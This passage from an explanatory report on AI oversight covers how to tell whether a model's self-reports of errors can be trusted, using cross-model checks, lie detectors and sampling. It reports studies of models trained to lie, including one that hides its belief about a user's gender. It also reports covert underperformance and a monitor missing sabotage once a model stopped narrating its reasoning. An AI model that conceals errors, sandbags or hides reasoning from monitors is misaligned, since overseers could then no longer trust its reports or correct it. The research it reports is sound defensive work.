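When two answers differ, the overseer still has to find out which one is right. Hu studied this with models that answered a multiple-choice question, saw how several other models had supposedly answered, and could then change their answers. A change does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks only harmful changes has to determine whether the original was right, which is the overseer's problem again. Hu tried to predict this from the models' stated confidence, word probabilities and hidden states. The best signals reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model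 family and the test. A classifier that used the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance (0.46). Picking the answer with the more convincing explanation would therefore be a mistake, at least for models like these.

The attempts should also stay separate. In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a person's hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but it switched after seeing that three other models had all chosen the reverse. In groups that answered repeatedly while seeing one another's choices, the result depended largely on which answers the members started with. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, and groups that began mostly wrong did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from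 6 to 24 members made no difference.

Hu's models were small or fairly old, and they saw the others' choices without any arguments. Stronger models might resist a mistaken majority better. But the reasoning about harmful changes applies to a model of any strength, because it follows from the definition of "harmful" used here.

### Asking a different model

A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another model. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which suggests that the answer is wrong (the right year is 1941). The measure is the perplexity formula from the discussion of unwritten reasoning, with the second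 model's probabilities applied to the first model's words.

On MMLU, the second model's surprise detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The difference was greatest where the first model was confidently wrong. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty did no better than chance (0.50), but Qwen2.5-7B's surprise at OLMo-7B's answers scored 0.90. The two models are about the same size, and across all pairs on this test, how much more capable the second model was had no clear relation to how well the method worked. Training on different data seems to have mattered more than greater ability.

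The second model's advantage depends on the task. On TriviaQA, several models' own uncertainty was at least as informative as the second model's surprise. On GSM8K, most of the second model's scores in the pairs that Gorbett and Jana highlight were between 0.65 and 0.70. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The scores also compare answers to different questions, so some of the signal may come from how hard a question is for the second model.

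An overseer can also ask a strong model to solve the problem itself and compare the results. Gorbett and Jana accept that this detects more errors, but it costs ten to a hundred times as much as their method. Their method makes more sense as a cheap first filter for choosing which answers to check fully. Neither approach helps with a misconception that both models picked up from similar training text, and the models' agreement could make the overseer more confident in a wrong answer.

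### Follow-up questions and lie detectors

An overseer could also ask the model whether it lied, and use a detector that does not take its reply at face value. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated four such detectors at AISI. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, which excludes honest mistakes. A model that sincerely reports 260 × 30 litres as a week's milk is not lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag the answer.

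To get real lies, the researchers first told models to lie about facts they could state correctly. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something without being told to. One version treated its user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, *allée*. When the user asked whether it knew her gender, it wrote in its reasoning that she was female and that it should not tell her, then answered that it had no information.

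The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Hidden states during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | The hidden state as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
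| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 questions on other subjects | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the whole transcript including the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. It scored this well partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. A model that left the belief out of its reasoning would be much harder for this detector to catch.

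Part of the drop in the other detectors comes from their thresholds. On the trained models, both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time. But the researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag only 1% of ordinary answers, and most of the trained models' lies apparently scored below that threshold.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. They think the detectors could more plausibly contribute to a wider audit. The detectors are even less useful for ordinary errors, since most unreported errors are probably not lies.

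### Telling an unnoticed error from a concealed one

An overseer who finds an unreported error can look at which other errors the model leaves out to help judge whether it missed this one or hid it. If the model fails to notice errors, its omissions should not depend on whether admitting them would count against it. If it reliably reports harmless slips but leaves out failed tests, concealment becomes more likely. The comparison works only if the two kinds of problem are about equally easy to notice.

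A second approach is to show the model the same work in a new conversation and present it as somebody else's. If the model still sees nothing wrong, it probably missed the error the first time. If it finds the error at once, inability probably doesn't explain why it didn't report the error before. It may have concealed the error, or it may have been lenient towards its own work. The overseer can then ask about the error directly, in a setting where admitting it has no bad consequences for the model.

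More attempts and a fresh conversation can reveal an error the model hasn't noticed, but a model that is hiding something can give the same false answer every time. OpenAI's assessment, quoted by the news site Transformer, is that if GPT-6 Astra deliberately and covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". According to Digital Applied, a monitor that read Fable 5's reasoning in one of Anthropic's tests caught every act of sabotage, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped narrating what it was doing.

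*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts for AISI. In a personal note on the results, Jordan Taylor writes that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it, as with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. A model that plans to deceive has to represent the plan somewhere and may write about it, but a model that is unaware of a problem cannot report it and tells no lie for a detector to find. The experts thought that reading hidden states and training for honesty were promising, but not yet mature enough to replace the kinds of oversight that are weakening.

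### When a self-report may count as evidence

A self-report can count as evidence if the overseer has measured how often the model flags its own errors in similar work. Planted errors are a poor substitute because models can handle them very differently. The simplest measurement is to check a random sample of unflagged tasks. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate in unflagged work is below 1%. In the example at the start, a sample of that size would contain about 20 errors. The overseer has to repeat the measurement when the model or the type of work changes.

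Overseers should also ask about particular actions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared what 11 frontier models said about themselves with what they did in four tasks. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, models' answers about a specific intended action predicted their behaviour about as well as people's answers do. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. When the question was in a separate conversation, the link disappeared for most models, which suggests that the models had partly been acting consistently with answers they could still see. The study covered intentions rather than errors, but it is a reason to ask "did you run these tests?" rather than "are you careful?"

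A model's warning about an error is more useful if it names something a person can check, such as a file, a line of code or a source. The overseer can then confirm the warning even if the model's hit rate is unknown. To rely on a statement that all is well, the overseer needs to know the hit rate and have some assurance that the model loses nothing by admitting an error and behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

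How much checking to add depends on the stakes. If a check costs $5 and always finds the error, checking an unflagged task in the first example is worth it if an error would cost more than about $76. If the model flagged 90% of its errors, the threshold would be about $430. Many mistakes in a tax return or a prescription cost that much, but few in a meeting summary do.

A self-report should never be the only safeguard for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, sending money or treating a patient, because even a prompt and honest admission comes after the damage. It also should not be the only safeguard when the model may have a reason to hide something, or when its inputs could be wrong in ways it cannot notice. If one model does the work, reviews it and writes the summary, the review and summary are not independent checks, because a false belief can pass through all three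 steps unchanged.
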